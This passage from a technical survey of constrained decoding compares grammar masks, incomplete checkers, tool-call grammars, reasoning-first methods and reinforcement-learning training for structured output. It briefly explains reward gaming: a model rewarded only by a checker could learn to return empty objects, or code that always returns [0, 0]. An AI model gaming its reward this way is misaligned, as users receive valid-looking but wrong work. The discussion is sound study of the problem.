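Scoring matters even more for small models. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short reasoning tasks, using a schema with only an answer field:

| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
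|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers, lenient score | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers, strict score | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask made almost no difference to the overall strict score, but far more of the errors were now ones that a parser can't catch. The two Qwen models lost accuracy on both scores, while SmolLM2 gained because it had rarely produced usable JSON without the mask.

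Ray's most striking result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt requested JSON and 48.0% right when a mask enforced it, although every output in both runs was valid. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries under the mask, only the duration was wrong. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting with Leo as 180 minutes.

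Ordinary masking distortion can't explain this, because every unmasked output was already valid and a complete checker would have had almost nothing to remove. Some masking software requires a particular field order or spacing that the final validator doesn't, which would make the mask incomplete. The two runs might also have differed in their prompts or software. Ray found elsewhere that SmolLM2's accuracy under a schema depended on which of two serving programs ran the model. A developer who sees this pattern should examine the masking software before training anything.

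### When the mask changes which actions are possible

A grammar for tool calls affects what a model can do as well as how it writes. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) describes an extreme case from a study by Li, Zhang and Lv, in which a JSON schema stopped every open-weight model they tested from calling tools. Qwen models start a tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema never permitted.

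Janghoon Lee tested a milder case, in which three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool suited the request. The mask permitted all eleven answers. For the smallest model in English, masking raised accuracy by 17.0 points on requests that needed a tool and lowered it by 29.5 points on requests that didn't. Across the three models and two languages, masking improved tool selection in all six cases, but it made the models significantly worse at declining in four and significantly better in none. A test set in which every request needs a tool would have shown only the improvement.

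A mask like this also ends the output as soon as the model has named a tool. To separate the two effects, Lee added a run that had no mask but stopped at the end of the first line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered accuracy on requests that needed no tool by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. The usual comparison would have shown only the net loss of half a point. Across the study, the mask mostly repaired damage from the stopping rule. It corrected 698 outputs that had been wrong in the run with early stopping, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer.

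Lee also looked at how much probability the unmasked model gave to forbidden first tokens. Below about 0.48, this probability didn't predict whether the mask would do harm, but above that level it predicted harm strongly. The result is exploratory and comes from small models on one task, so it is only a rough guide to how much probability on forbidden tokens deserves attention.

### Three sets of programs

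An incomplete checker does the most damage when it rejects things the model often writes. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, describe this in terms of three sets of programs:

- $L_M$, the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write
- $L_C$, the programs that the checker accepts
- $L_T$, the programs that are valid in the target language

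They define alignment as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. Nobody can count these sets for a real programming language, but the definition helps show when an incomplete checker is harmless. Suppose the target is Java 25 and the checker accepts only Java 8, an older version with fewer features. If the model has seen only Java 8 in training, the checker blocks no valid code that the model was likely to write. But if the model knows Java 25, the same checker can force it away from its usual way of solving a problem.

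To measure the effect, Biagiola and colleagues used the TypeScript checker built by Mündler and colleagues and the same six models. They ran each programming problem ten times at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The table shows some of the results at temperature 0.1.

| Model | Passed tests, no mask | Passed tests, mask | Compiled, no mask | Compiled, mask |
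|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Unmasked models passed more tests in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. Mündler and colleagues had reported gains with the same checker, but they used it only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile.

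Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a mask and that compiled, the checker rejected 982, or 23%. The checker doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the program. With the mask, 3.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's programs hit the token or time limit, while none did without it. The average surprise was significantly higher with the mask than without it on 22% of problems, and lower on 2%. It didn't differ on problems that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the mask, which suggests that masking did little harm where the checker accepted the model's usual solution.

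One problem asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to $n$, that is, numbers that read the same in both directions. Gemma-2-2B's unmasked solution loops over the numbers and calls a function named `isPalindrome`, which it defines below the loop. TypeScript allows this. With the mask, it goes wrong as follows:

1. Inside the loop, the model writes `is`. The checker accepts this, because some existing function names begin with those letters.
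2. The model's preferred continuation is `Palindrome`. The checker rejects it, because the program hasn't defined a function called `isPalindrome` yet.
3. The model has to complete the name of an existing function and writes `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number".
4. Further down, the model puts the palindrome test in a function called `isN`, which the program never calls.
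5. The program compiles and gives the wrong result.

`isNaN` returns false for any whole number, so the program would count no palindromes if the rest of the loop stayed the same. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` led the model to repeat the same text until it reached the limit.

### One forbidden space

A complete checker for TypeScript may not be feasible, so Biagiola and colleagues also studied TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They wrote a complete grammar for it and then removed one feature at a time, without limiting what data a file could hold. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer on 100 tasks, each run ten times.

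| Grammar | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys (a short form for nested data) | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped Gemma-2-2B most, because about 41% of its unmasked outputs didn't parse. The 80-billion-parameter model made almost no syntax errors, so a complete mask had almost nothing to fix.

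Forbidding a single optional space then cut that model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. In TOML, `port=80` and `port = 80` mean the same thing, but about 97% of the model's outputs under this grammar hit the token or time limit. Models usually write the space and the equals sign together as one token. When the mask removes that token, the remaining options probably include letters that make the key longer, and the model can keep extending it without ever reaching the equals sign. Losing comments and dotted keys did no harm. The damage therefore depends less on how many rules a grammar is missing than on how often the model would have used them and what it writes instead.

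If the loss comes from an incomplete checker, the most direct fix is to extend the checker. If that is impractical, the developer can apply the mask only to outputs that fail without it, or train the model to stay within what the checker accepts. Such training narrowed the gap for TypeScript but didn't always close it.

### From symptom to remedy

Masked decoding can also use more tokens than necessary, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways and a mask checks only whether the text is valid. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, decoding greedily under a mask, once gave a single space a slightly higher score than the usual token for three spaces. It then continued with smaller pieces, splitting "house" into three tokens, and used about 40% more tokens overall.

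Several of the causes below can occur together, so it is worth repeating the three runs after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when the prompt only requests the format, and the mask adds little | The format request shortens or redirects the model's reasoning | Let the model reason before it formats the answer |
| Accuracy falls mainly under the mask, and the schema has only an answer field | The mask leaves no room for working | Add a reasoning field, or start the mask after the reasoning |
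| The unmasked model gives correct answers that count as failures | The scorer or schema is stricter than the application | Accept every format that the application can use |
| The checker rejects correct outputs, or valid outputs change at temperature zero | The checker is incomplete, or the two runs differ in some other way | Compare prompts and software, then extend the checker or mask only failed outputs |
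| Outputs repeat themselves or reach a limit only under the mask | The mask blocks a token that the model relies on | Find the step where permitted mass collapses and permit the usual token if it is valid |
| The model never calls a tool, or rarely declines to call one | The grammar omits an action, or the mask favours naming a tool | Add the missing action, and test requests that need no tool |
| Accuracy falls when the output has to stop early, even without a mask | The stopping rule cuts off the answer | Allow a longer output |
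| The checker is complete, but masked outputs are valid, wrong and improbable under the unmasked model | Masking one token at a time distorts the choice between outputs | Use a sampling correction, or train the model with the mask |
| The same text takes more tokens under the mask | The model has split the text in an unusual way | Insert the standard tokens wherever the grammar fixes the text |

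## Dividing the work between model and controller

Once a developer knows where the loss comes from, they can decide which parts of the job to give the controller and which to leave to the model's weights. This depends mainly on five facts about the task. It makes sense to establish them in the order below, because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

### What the choice depends on

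A mask works only if a program can tell from a partial output whether a valid completion remains. JSON syntax allows this check after every token. Unit tests don't, because they need complete code to run, but a controller can still test finished candidates and keep one that passes. If no program can judge even a finished output, as with tact, the behavior must be taught mostly through training.

If a program can check partial outputs, the developer should find out whether the program is complete. If it is incomplete, the safer choice is to extend it before using it, or to use it only on outputs that have already failed.

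How much enforcement is worth depends on the consequences of a single violation. Suppose 93% of a model's outputs match the required schema. If the system can simply retry after a failure, it needs about 1.08 attempts on average per valid output. But an agent that makes twenty tool calls in a row without retries would make all twenty correctly only 23% of the time. Retries can also take more attempts than this average, since a model that fails on a schema once may fail on it again. And if a malformed call could delete a file or send money, the system has to check the call before executing it.

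Rules belong in the controller if they change often. A company may write a new schema in the morning and need it to work by the afternoon, which leaves no time to train the model on it. The grammar of an established programming language changes slowly enough for a model to learn it.

Finally, the division of work depends on how often the model already complies. *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with masks under strict scoring. On grade-school mathematics in JSON, Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.1% when a prompt described the format and 86.4% with a mask. When translating English sentences into formal logic, the same model scored 0% with the prompt and 18.7% with the mask. The mask was necessary for any correct answers in the logic notation, which the model couldn't write reliably, but it lowered the score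 for JSON, which the model already wrote well.

### Three cases

| | JSON tool call | Type-correct code | Tone or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check a partial output? | Yes | Yes, with a specialised type checker | No |
| Is the checker complete? | Nearly, for simple schemas | Often not | No exact checker exists |
| What does one violation cost? | A failed or wrong action | Usually a retry | Anything from annoyance to serious harm |
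| How often does the rule change? | With every new tool | With new language versions and libraries | Seldom |
| Does the model already comply? | Usually | Usually, in common languages | Usually, but rare failures matter |
| Work for the controller | Tool names, field names and types | Repairing programs that don't compile | Screening finished replies |
| Work for the model | Whether to call a tool, which one, and with what values | Writing the program | The behaviour itself |

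For tool calls, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that expects the number of passengers as an integer. Without a mask, the model might write "two" or put the digit in quotation marks, and either could crash the booking program. The mask guarantees an integer, but it would also permit 3 when the customer asked for two seats, so the model still has to read the request correctly.

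The compiler catches type errors before anyone runs the program, so they have little consequence. Strong models also make few of them, and Biagiola and colleagues found that an incomplete mask can do more harm than good. It is probably best to use the mask only for programs that fail to compile, as Mündler and colleagues did. An obscure language such as TileLang is different, because the model may keep writing wrong names that a mask can rule out with little computation.

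A mask is a poor tool for controlling tone or safety. A list of forbidden words would block a nurse's question about overdoses and allow an insult made of ordinary words. A learned classifier can judge whole replies, but it misses some violations and flags some acceptable replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 breaks a safety rule, and the classifier catches 90% of violations while flagging 1% of acceptable replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 violations, miss 10, and flag 999 acceptable replies. A stricter classifier would miss fewer violations but flag more acceptable replies. Training that halved the model's violation rate would also halve the number of missed violations, with no extra false alarms. The classifier is still useful as a second check, particularly if a flagged reply only means that the model generates another one.

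### Reasoning before the mask starts

If a format lowers accuracy, a developer can often recover much of the loss without training by letting the model reason in free text first. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do this within one call, using a method they call In-Writing:

1. The model reasons with no mask.
2. The controller watches for a trigger, such as the special token with which the model ends its reply.
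3. When the trigger appears, the controller switches on the mask instead of stopping.
4. The model writes its final answer as a JSON object, with all its reasoning still in view.

The last step adds only 5 to 20 tokens, and the choice of trigger matters much more than this overhead. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version in which an opening brace could start the mask. Braces can appear in mathematical notation, for instance, so the mask may start in the middle of a calculation and cut the reasoning short, which they call premature triggering. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% when either a brace or the end token could start the mask, and 93.4% when only the end token could. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% both ways, so testing only that model would not have revealed the problem.

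Qwen3.5-9B scored 85.7% on the same problems with the whole output masked and a reasoning field inside the JSON. In-Writing also did better in most other comparisons. One exception was a task about tracking objects as people swapped them, where Qwen3.5-2B scored 61.7% with the whole output masked and 50.5% with In-Writing.

Some of the reported gains over free text are much larger, but they come from how answers were extracted, not from better reasoning. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, Llama 3 8B scored 41.9% in free text and 70.3% with In-Writing, although the reasoning was identical. A free-text answer counted only if it followed a set phrase such as "answer is:", which the model often left out. When a larger model extracted the answers from the same free text, the score was 70.1%.

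Writing the final JSON can correct an answer or spoil it. In one multiple-choice problem, the reasoning ended with the name Helga, and the JSON correctly gave the letter A. In another problem, the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the JSON gave 52, and in a third, the reasoning ended with 0 but the JSON gave 30. The reasoning was already wrong in the last two, but the same copying error could ruin a correct answer. For numerical tasks, a short program can compare the final number in the reasoning with the one in the JSON and flag any mismatch.

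Nguyen and colleagues also report gains of up to 32 points over CRANE, an earlier method that switches between free and masked text during the reasoning itself. This comparison is less reliable because they took CRANE's scores from its original paper but marked their own outputs by hand, ignoring some differences in the formulas' notation for division and rounding.

Many recent models have a thinking mode, which has much the same effect because it produces a block of reasoning before the visible reply. Lee and colleagues compared formatted answers with and without thinking in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Thinking significantly improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Most of the drops came on logic puzzles. Thinking didn't repair the damage that LaTeX formatting did to writing quality, and sometimes made it worse. Even when the prompt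 requested a format, fewer than about 3% of the sentences in the thinking block mentioned formatting, which suggests that the models solved the problem before turning to the format.

### Drafts and second passes

The alternative is to generate twice. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Reddy and colleagues propose, a model first writes an unmasked draft. The controller then adds the draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under the mask. The mask permits the same tokens as it would without the draft, but the draft makes the right ones more probable, which raises the total probability of the permitted tokens.

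The table shows the percentage of correct answers under strict scoring.

| Model | School maths, mask only | School maths, draft first | Competition maths, mask only | Competition maths, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
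| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

A draft both raises the probability mass on permitted tokens and gives the model space to work through the problem, and Reddy and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Even with a draft, Qwen2.5-14B solved 58.6% of the competition problems, well below the 76.0% it solved in free text.

The second generation takes more computation and time, although a small model can do the formatting. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model writing drafts for a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter scored about 91%. This beat the 14-billion-parameter model under a mask alone, though the two smaller models together had 39% fewer parameters. A developer with more computation available can generate several drafts, take a majority vote and format only the winner. Averaged over six models, going from one draft to thirteen raised accuracy on school mathematics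 from 78% to 83%, with most of the gain coming from the first seven drafts. Voting among thirteen masked outputs reached 73%.

Lee and colleagues tested a very similar arrangement, in which the prompt for the first call leaves out the format and the second call reformats the answer, with or without a mask. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also helped with writing. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the text. The arrangement requires a second call and roughly twice as many tokens.

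| Arrangement | Added cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then a masked answer in the same call | 5 to 20 tokens beyond the reasoning | The mask starts too early, or the answer is copied wrongly |
| Thinking mode | The thinking tokens | Lower accuracy on some tasks |
| Draft, then a masked second generation | A second generation, possibly by a smaller model | The formatter changes the answer |
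| Free answer, then a reformatting call | About twice the tokens | Delay, and invalid output if the second call has no mask |

In-Writing requires the fewest resources of these and is a sensible one to try first. All four delay the first usable token until the reasoning is over, so they may not suit an application that has to respond immediately.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic split the work

Both companies use training and a mask together. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and that 93% of its outputs then matched the schema on the company's own benchmark. Adding a mask raised this to 100%. An older model, GPT-4-0613, had scored below 40%. These figures measure only whether the output fits the schema, and OpenAI warns that the values inside it can still be wrong.

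OpenAI turns each schema into a context-free grammar and stores the result, so only the first request with a schema was delayed, by up to 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. The grammar can describe structures that contain others of the same kind, such as a page element that holds other page elements. Simpler controllers based on finite automata can't do this in general.

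Anthropic announced a comparable feature fifteen months later, in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, the mask enforces field names and types. Switching on the feature also changes the prompt, because Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format. The mask can't enforce a minimum or maximum value, so most of Anthropic's client libraries move such limits into the field's description, where the model can read them. Some of the libraries then check the finished answer against the original limits. Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to the model's thinking, so the model can reason freely before the masked reply.

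The documentation also covers some details that could catch a developer out:

- The mask doesn't guarantee capitalisation. If a schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", so programs should ignore case when they compare such values.
- Anthropic's models write required fields before optional ones. If the answer is required and the explanation is optional, the answer comes first and the explanation can't help the model reach it. OpenAI's models follow the order in the schema.
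- A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning can cause Claude to refuse the request. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation and leaving the reasoning to the thinking block. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, by contrast, recommended a separate reasoning field.

Masks have a drawback even when they work well, because complex schemas produce very large grammars. Anthropic allows at most 20 strictly enforced tools per request and advises developers to reserve enforcement for tools where a violation would cause real problems. For simpler tools, it relies on the model to follow the schema without enforcement.

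### Leaving room to decline

A forced format can leave a model no way to decline a request, so both companies provide a separate channel for refusals. OpenAI returns them in a field called `refusal`, outside the requested JSON. Anthropic marks the response with the stop reason `refusal`, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The request still succeeds at the network level, so a program has to check the stop reason before parsing the text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* suggests sending a refused request to a fallback model.

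A model may also need to decline for ordinary reasons. If someone pastes a poem into a form that extracts invoice details, no correct invoice exists, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide warns that the model may invent one. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. The schema has to permit that reply, for example by allowing a field to be null. Similarly, a model with tools may need to answer without calling one. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that developers can force a call to one of the available tools, but the default setting lets the model answer in words. Forcing a call makes sense only if every request needs a tool.

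### When training is worth its cost

Training makes little sense until easier fixes have been tried. If the checker rejects correct answers, extending it to accept them helps every model that uses it, whereas training would teach one model to avoid those answers. If the model has no room to reason, adding a free-text stage takes a few tokens. Better descriptions of the format seem to help less, since Lee and colleagues found that schemas and worked examples in the prompt left most of the loss.

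If a second pass solves the problem, the choice between using it and training the model depends partly on cost. Suppose the second pass costs $0.001 per answer, and training a model to do without it costs $20,000, including the tests. Training then pays for itself after 20 million answers. A service that handles 200,000 requests a day would reach that point in 100 days, as long as the format stayed the same. If the format changed every month, training would never pay for itself.

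The case for training is stronger when the rule is stable and the model still does badly under a complete checker, even with room to reason. Training may also be the only option if users can't wait for a second pass or long reasoning. No exact checker exists for tone or safety, so developers have to rely mainly on training for these from the start.

Training for one format may not carry over to another. With the same prompt and XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano solved 29.5% of competition mathematics problems, while the older GPT-5 nano solved 86.7%. The newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution. It did well with a JSON mask, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it on structured output mainly in JSON. A developer who trains a model for one format should therefore test every other format it has to produce.

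## Training a model for a fixed constraint

Training for a fixed constraint can take from about an hour of sampling to most of a day on a data-centre GPU. The method that needs the least compute trains a small controller to correct the mask and leaves the language model unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning usually needs more compute, and reinforcement learning needs more still because the model has to generate new outputs throughout training. The reward in reinforcement learning can come from the checker or measure the quality of outputs generated under the mask.

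### Correcting the mask with a small controller

Özgü and colleagues call the validity predictor described earlier SHIM. To train it, they run the masking tool's parser over 1,000 unmasked outputs and label every step 1 if the whole output is valid and 0 if it isn't. The predictor uses the parser's position, the next token, and how much of the current grammar symbol the text has completed.

During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the prediction for that token. For example, the earlier grammar accepts `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1. If the model picks each digit at random, only one in 16 of the strings that start with 0 is valid, but all of the strings that start with 1 are. An accurate predictor therefore gives an opening 1 sixteen times the weight of an opening 0. As a result, `00000` makes up one in 17 outputs, which is the correct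 share, instead of one in two.

Mistral-7B took 3.4 seconds per output in these tests, so collecting 1,000 samples would take just under an hour. The results were less consistent on database queries than on the bit-vector grammars. The logistic regression came closer than masking to the conditional distribution on three of four queries, but moved further away on the fourth, where the KL divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.38. It also took 4.8 seconds per answer, compared with 3.9 for masking. A simpler version, which used only the next token, failed badly on a database with column names such as `Num_of_Audience` and `NumOfAudience`, which differ only after several tokens. The divergence there rose from 0.08 to 1.99.

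SHIM also needs some valid outputs to learn from. Only 2 of 500 attempts at the SQLite scripts mentioned earlier were valid, and at that rate 1,000 samples would contain about four. SHIM restores the model's own preferences, so if those preferences are wrong, it can't help and the weights have to change.

### Supervised fine-tuning on valid outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs by making their tokens more probable. The model doesn't generate anything during this training, but someone has to supply examples that are both valid and correct.

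The model can often supply its own training examples. The developer runs it without a mask and keeps the outputs that pass both the checker and a correctness test. If 30% pass, 3,000 examples take 10,000 attempts. At the SQLite scripts' rate of 0.4%, 3,000 valid examples would take 750,000 attempts, and some of those examples would still be useless.

Examples generated under the mask are all valid, but fine-tuning copies the distribution of its examples, including any distortion from the mask. In the two-token example, two thirds of masked outputs are `x p`, so a model that learned this distribution perfectly would write `x p` two thirds of the time even without the mask. Masked outputs are usable as examples only if the developer removes the wrong ones.

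In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow JSON schemas. They collected 40,706 schemas, mostly long and deeply nested, from GitHub and a public schema store, but neither automatic generators nor prompted language models could produce enough valid example outputs for the complicated ones.

Supervised fine-tuning also gives little weight to rare syntax errors. One wrong bracket among 300 tokens barely changes the average surprise, but it makes the whole output invalid. A model with a 0.1% chance of a syntax error at each token would write a valid 300-token output only 74% of the time. Reinforcement learning scores the output as a whole, so the model can lose the entire reward over a single bracket. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) suggests that this is why reinforcement learning taught its model JSON syntax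 better than supervised training did.

### Rewarding compliance with a schema

Lu and colleagues avoided the need for examples with a method they call schema reinforcement learning. The model generates several unmasked outputs for each schema, a validator scores them, and training rewards those that fit the schema.

A pass-or-fail score gives the model little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails. The validator therefore scores each output by its share of correct tokens, so an output with 90 correct tokens out of 100 scores 0.9 instead of 0. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks the rest. A separate reward model, trained alongside the language model, provides a second score. The update uses the sum of the advantages from both scores.

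Lu and colleagues also used a variant of JSON that permits comments, so that the model could work out what each field requires in a comment before writing the field. The validator ignores the comments. In short training runs with Llama 3.2 3B, a pass-or-fail reward raised the score on their schema benchmark from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the more detailed validator to that setup raised it to 35.6%, while adding the comments raised it to 44.9%.

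The table compares full training runs. The schema score is the share of outputs that are valid for schemas held out from training, and the last two rows come from a separate tool-calling benchmark.

| Measure | 8B untrained | 8B supervised | 8B reinforcement | 3B untrained | 3B supervised | 3B reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema benchmark | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
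| School mathematics in JSON | 95.9% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Tool calls, overall | 24.1% | 52.7% | 70.1% | 35.7% | 64.1% | 57.0% |
| Declining when no tool fits | 60.1% | 25.5% | 65.7% | 73.3% | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on the schema benchmark at both model sizes. On tool calls, it did better with the larger model and worse with the smaller one. Three of the four trained models became less likely to decline when no tool suited the request. The untrained models' scores on this measure are partly misleading, since a model that can hardly write a valid tool call will seldom call a tool by mistake.

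The fixed constraint here is the schema language. Each prompt contains its schema, so the trained models could follow schemas they had never seen without new training. Masking was a poor alternative for this benchmark because XGrammar didn't support most of the schemas, and the 8B model scored 7.7% with it.

The benchmark's main task is to write any JSON that fits a schema, so a compliant answer is nearly always correct. In most applications, an answer can fit the schema and still be wrong. For example, if every field in a schema is optional, an empty object satisfies it, so a model rewarded only for compliance could learn to return empty objects.

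### When compliance and correctness come apart

Biagiola and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on TypeScript, where the two differ greatly. They asked whether a model could learn to avoid the features the incomplete type checker rejects, such as calls to functions defined later in the program.

The study used the weakest and strongest of its six models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, and two collections of short programming problems with tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The training problems were those on which fewer than 10% of a model's unmasked programs passed the checker, about a quarter of each collection. A program earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 if not. The reward is informative only for unmasked programs, because nearly every masked program that finishes would earn it.

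The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of eight programs, and each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight pass the checker, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If none passes, every advantage is zero, and the group affects training only through the penalty for drifting from the original model. On a problem where 5% of programs pass, about two groups in three would contain no passing program.

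Training adjusted only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and left the original weights fixed. This reduces the memory needed and the risk that the model loses other abilities. The table shows the share of programs that passed their tests, averaged over ten runs at temperature 0.1.

| Model and problems | Masked, before | Masked, after | Unmasked, before | Unmasked, after |
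|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, training closed more than half of the gap between masked and unmasked generation. Much of the improvement came from more programs finishing. On HumanEval, the share of masked programs that hit the token or time limit fell from 3.5% to 0.4%, and the checker also crashed less often. The trained model still did better without the mask.

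After training, Gemma-2-2B scored almost the same on HumanEval with and without the mask, but only because its unmasked results got worse. With the mask, the share of programs that compiled rose from 90.7% to 99.0%, while the share that passed their tests stayed at 32%.

The palindrome problem from earlier shows how this can happen. Consider three programs that a model might write for it:

| Program | Correct? | Reward from the checker | Reward if tests must also pass |
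|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `isPalindrome`, defined further down | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Calls the built-in `isNaN` instead | No | 1 | 0 |
| Tests for a palindrome inside the loop | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The checker gives the wrong program with `isNaN` the same reward as the correct one with the test inside the loop, and training on this reward makes a correct program with a helper function less probable. A function that always returns `[0, 0]` would also earn the full reward. Requiring programs to pass the tests as well removes this problem, but fewer will succeed, so more groups will contain no successes at the start of training.

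Biagiola and colleagues trained on problems from the same collections they used for evaluation, so the gains may not carry over fully to new problems. The reward gave no information about whether a program was correct, so the models couldn't simply memorise solutions that passed the tests, but they could learn which features to avoid on particular problems. Qwen2.5-32B trained on 40 of the 159 HumanEval problems. Its average gain of 5.3 points could have come from a 21-point improvement on those 40 and none on the rest. Anyone repeating the experiment should keep the test problems out of training.

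### Adding correctness to the reward

Hu and Wu combined both aims in one reward when they trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON. An output earned up to 1 point for parsing, 1 for containing the required fields, and 0.5 for how closely its content matched a reference recipe, with smaller adjustments for formatting and length. The model learned the syntax in roughly the first 100 training steps. The content score then rose more slowly over the next 150.

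| Method | Valid JSON | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 80.0% | 90.8 |
| Training on pairs of valid and invalid outputs | 88.4% | 82.0% | 90.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 84.5% | 90.6 |
| Mask, no reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 79.5% | 15.2 |

Removing different parts of the reward caused different failures. Without the points for parsing, only 68.3% of outputs were valid JSON. Without the points for required fields, 90.5% were still valid, but structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6% because outputs left out fields such as the cooking steps.

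Some of these figures are weak evidence. The paper reports results for a baseline that its limitations section describes as missing. Its mask also made generation about six times slower, whereas Dang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 8%, so the difference probably comes from the masking software. The training time, about 11 hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming graphics card, is still a useful guide.

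After training, about 8% of outputs were still invalid. An application that can't tolerate this also needs a mask, and Hu and Wu suggest combining it with training. The mask may have little effect on a well-trained model, though. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that write formal descriptions of business processes, and found that a grammar mask had no clear effect on a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a well-designed reward. Models with weaker training produced valid outputs somewhat more often under the mask, but it didn't fix quality problems.

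### Rewarding quality under the mask

If the mask is on during training, every finished rollout is valid, so the reward can measure quality instead of validity. GrammarRL trains models this way and needs inputs but no correct answers. Tuccio and colleagues tested it on translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), assigning scientific abstracts to a field and a subfield, and extracting names from sentences.

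For each input, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model generates three outputs by sampling under the mask.
2. Beam search, also under the mask, adds one more candidate. This introduces an output that is more probable overall than most samples.
3. A frozen copy of the original model calculates a direct reward for each candidate, based on how probable the candidate is given the input.
4. The same frozen model calculates a reverse reward, based on how probable the input is given the candidate. The prompt for this step asks the model to reconstruct the original text.
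5. The training program combines the two rewards and compares each candidate with the other three.
6. The update makes candidates with above-average rewards more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen model.

The rewards are average log-probabilities per token:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{k} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_k \mid \tau(y), x_{<k})$$

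Here $|y|$ and $|x|$ are the numbers of tokens in the output and the input, and $\tau(y)$ is the prompt that contains the candidate and asks for the input. Both rewards, and the update itself, use probabilities from before the mask. The combined reward is

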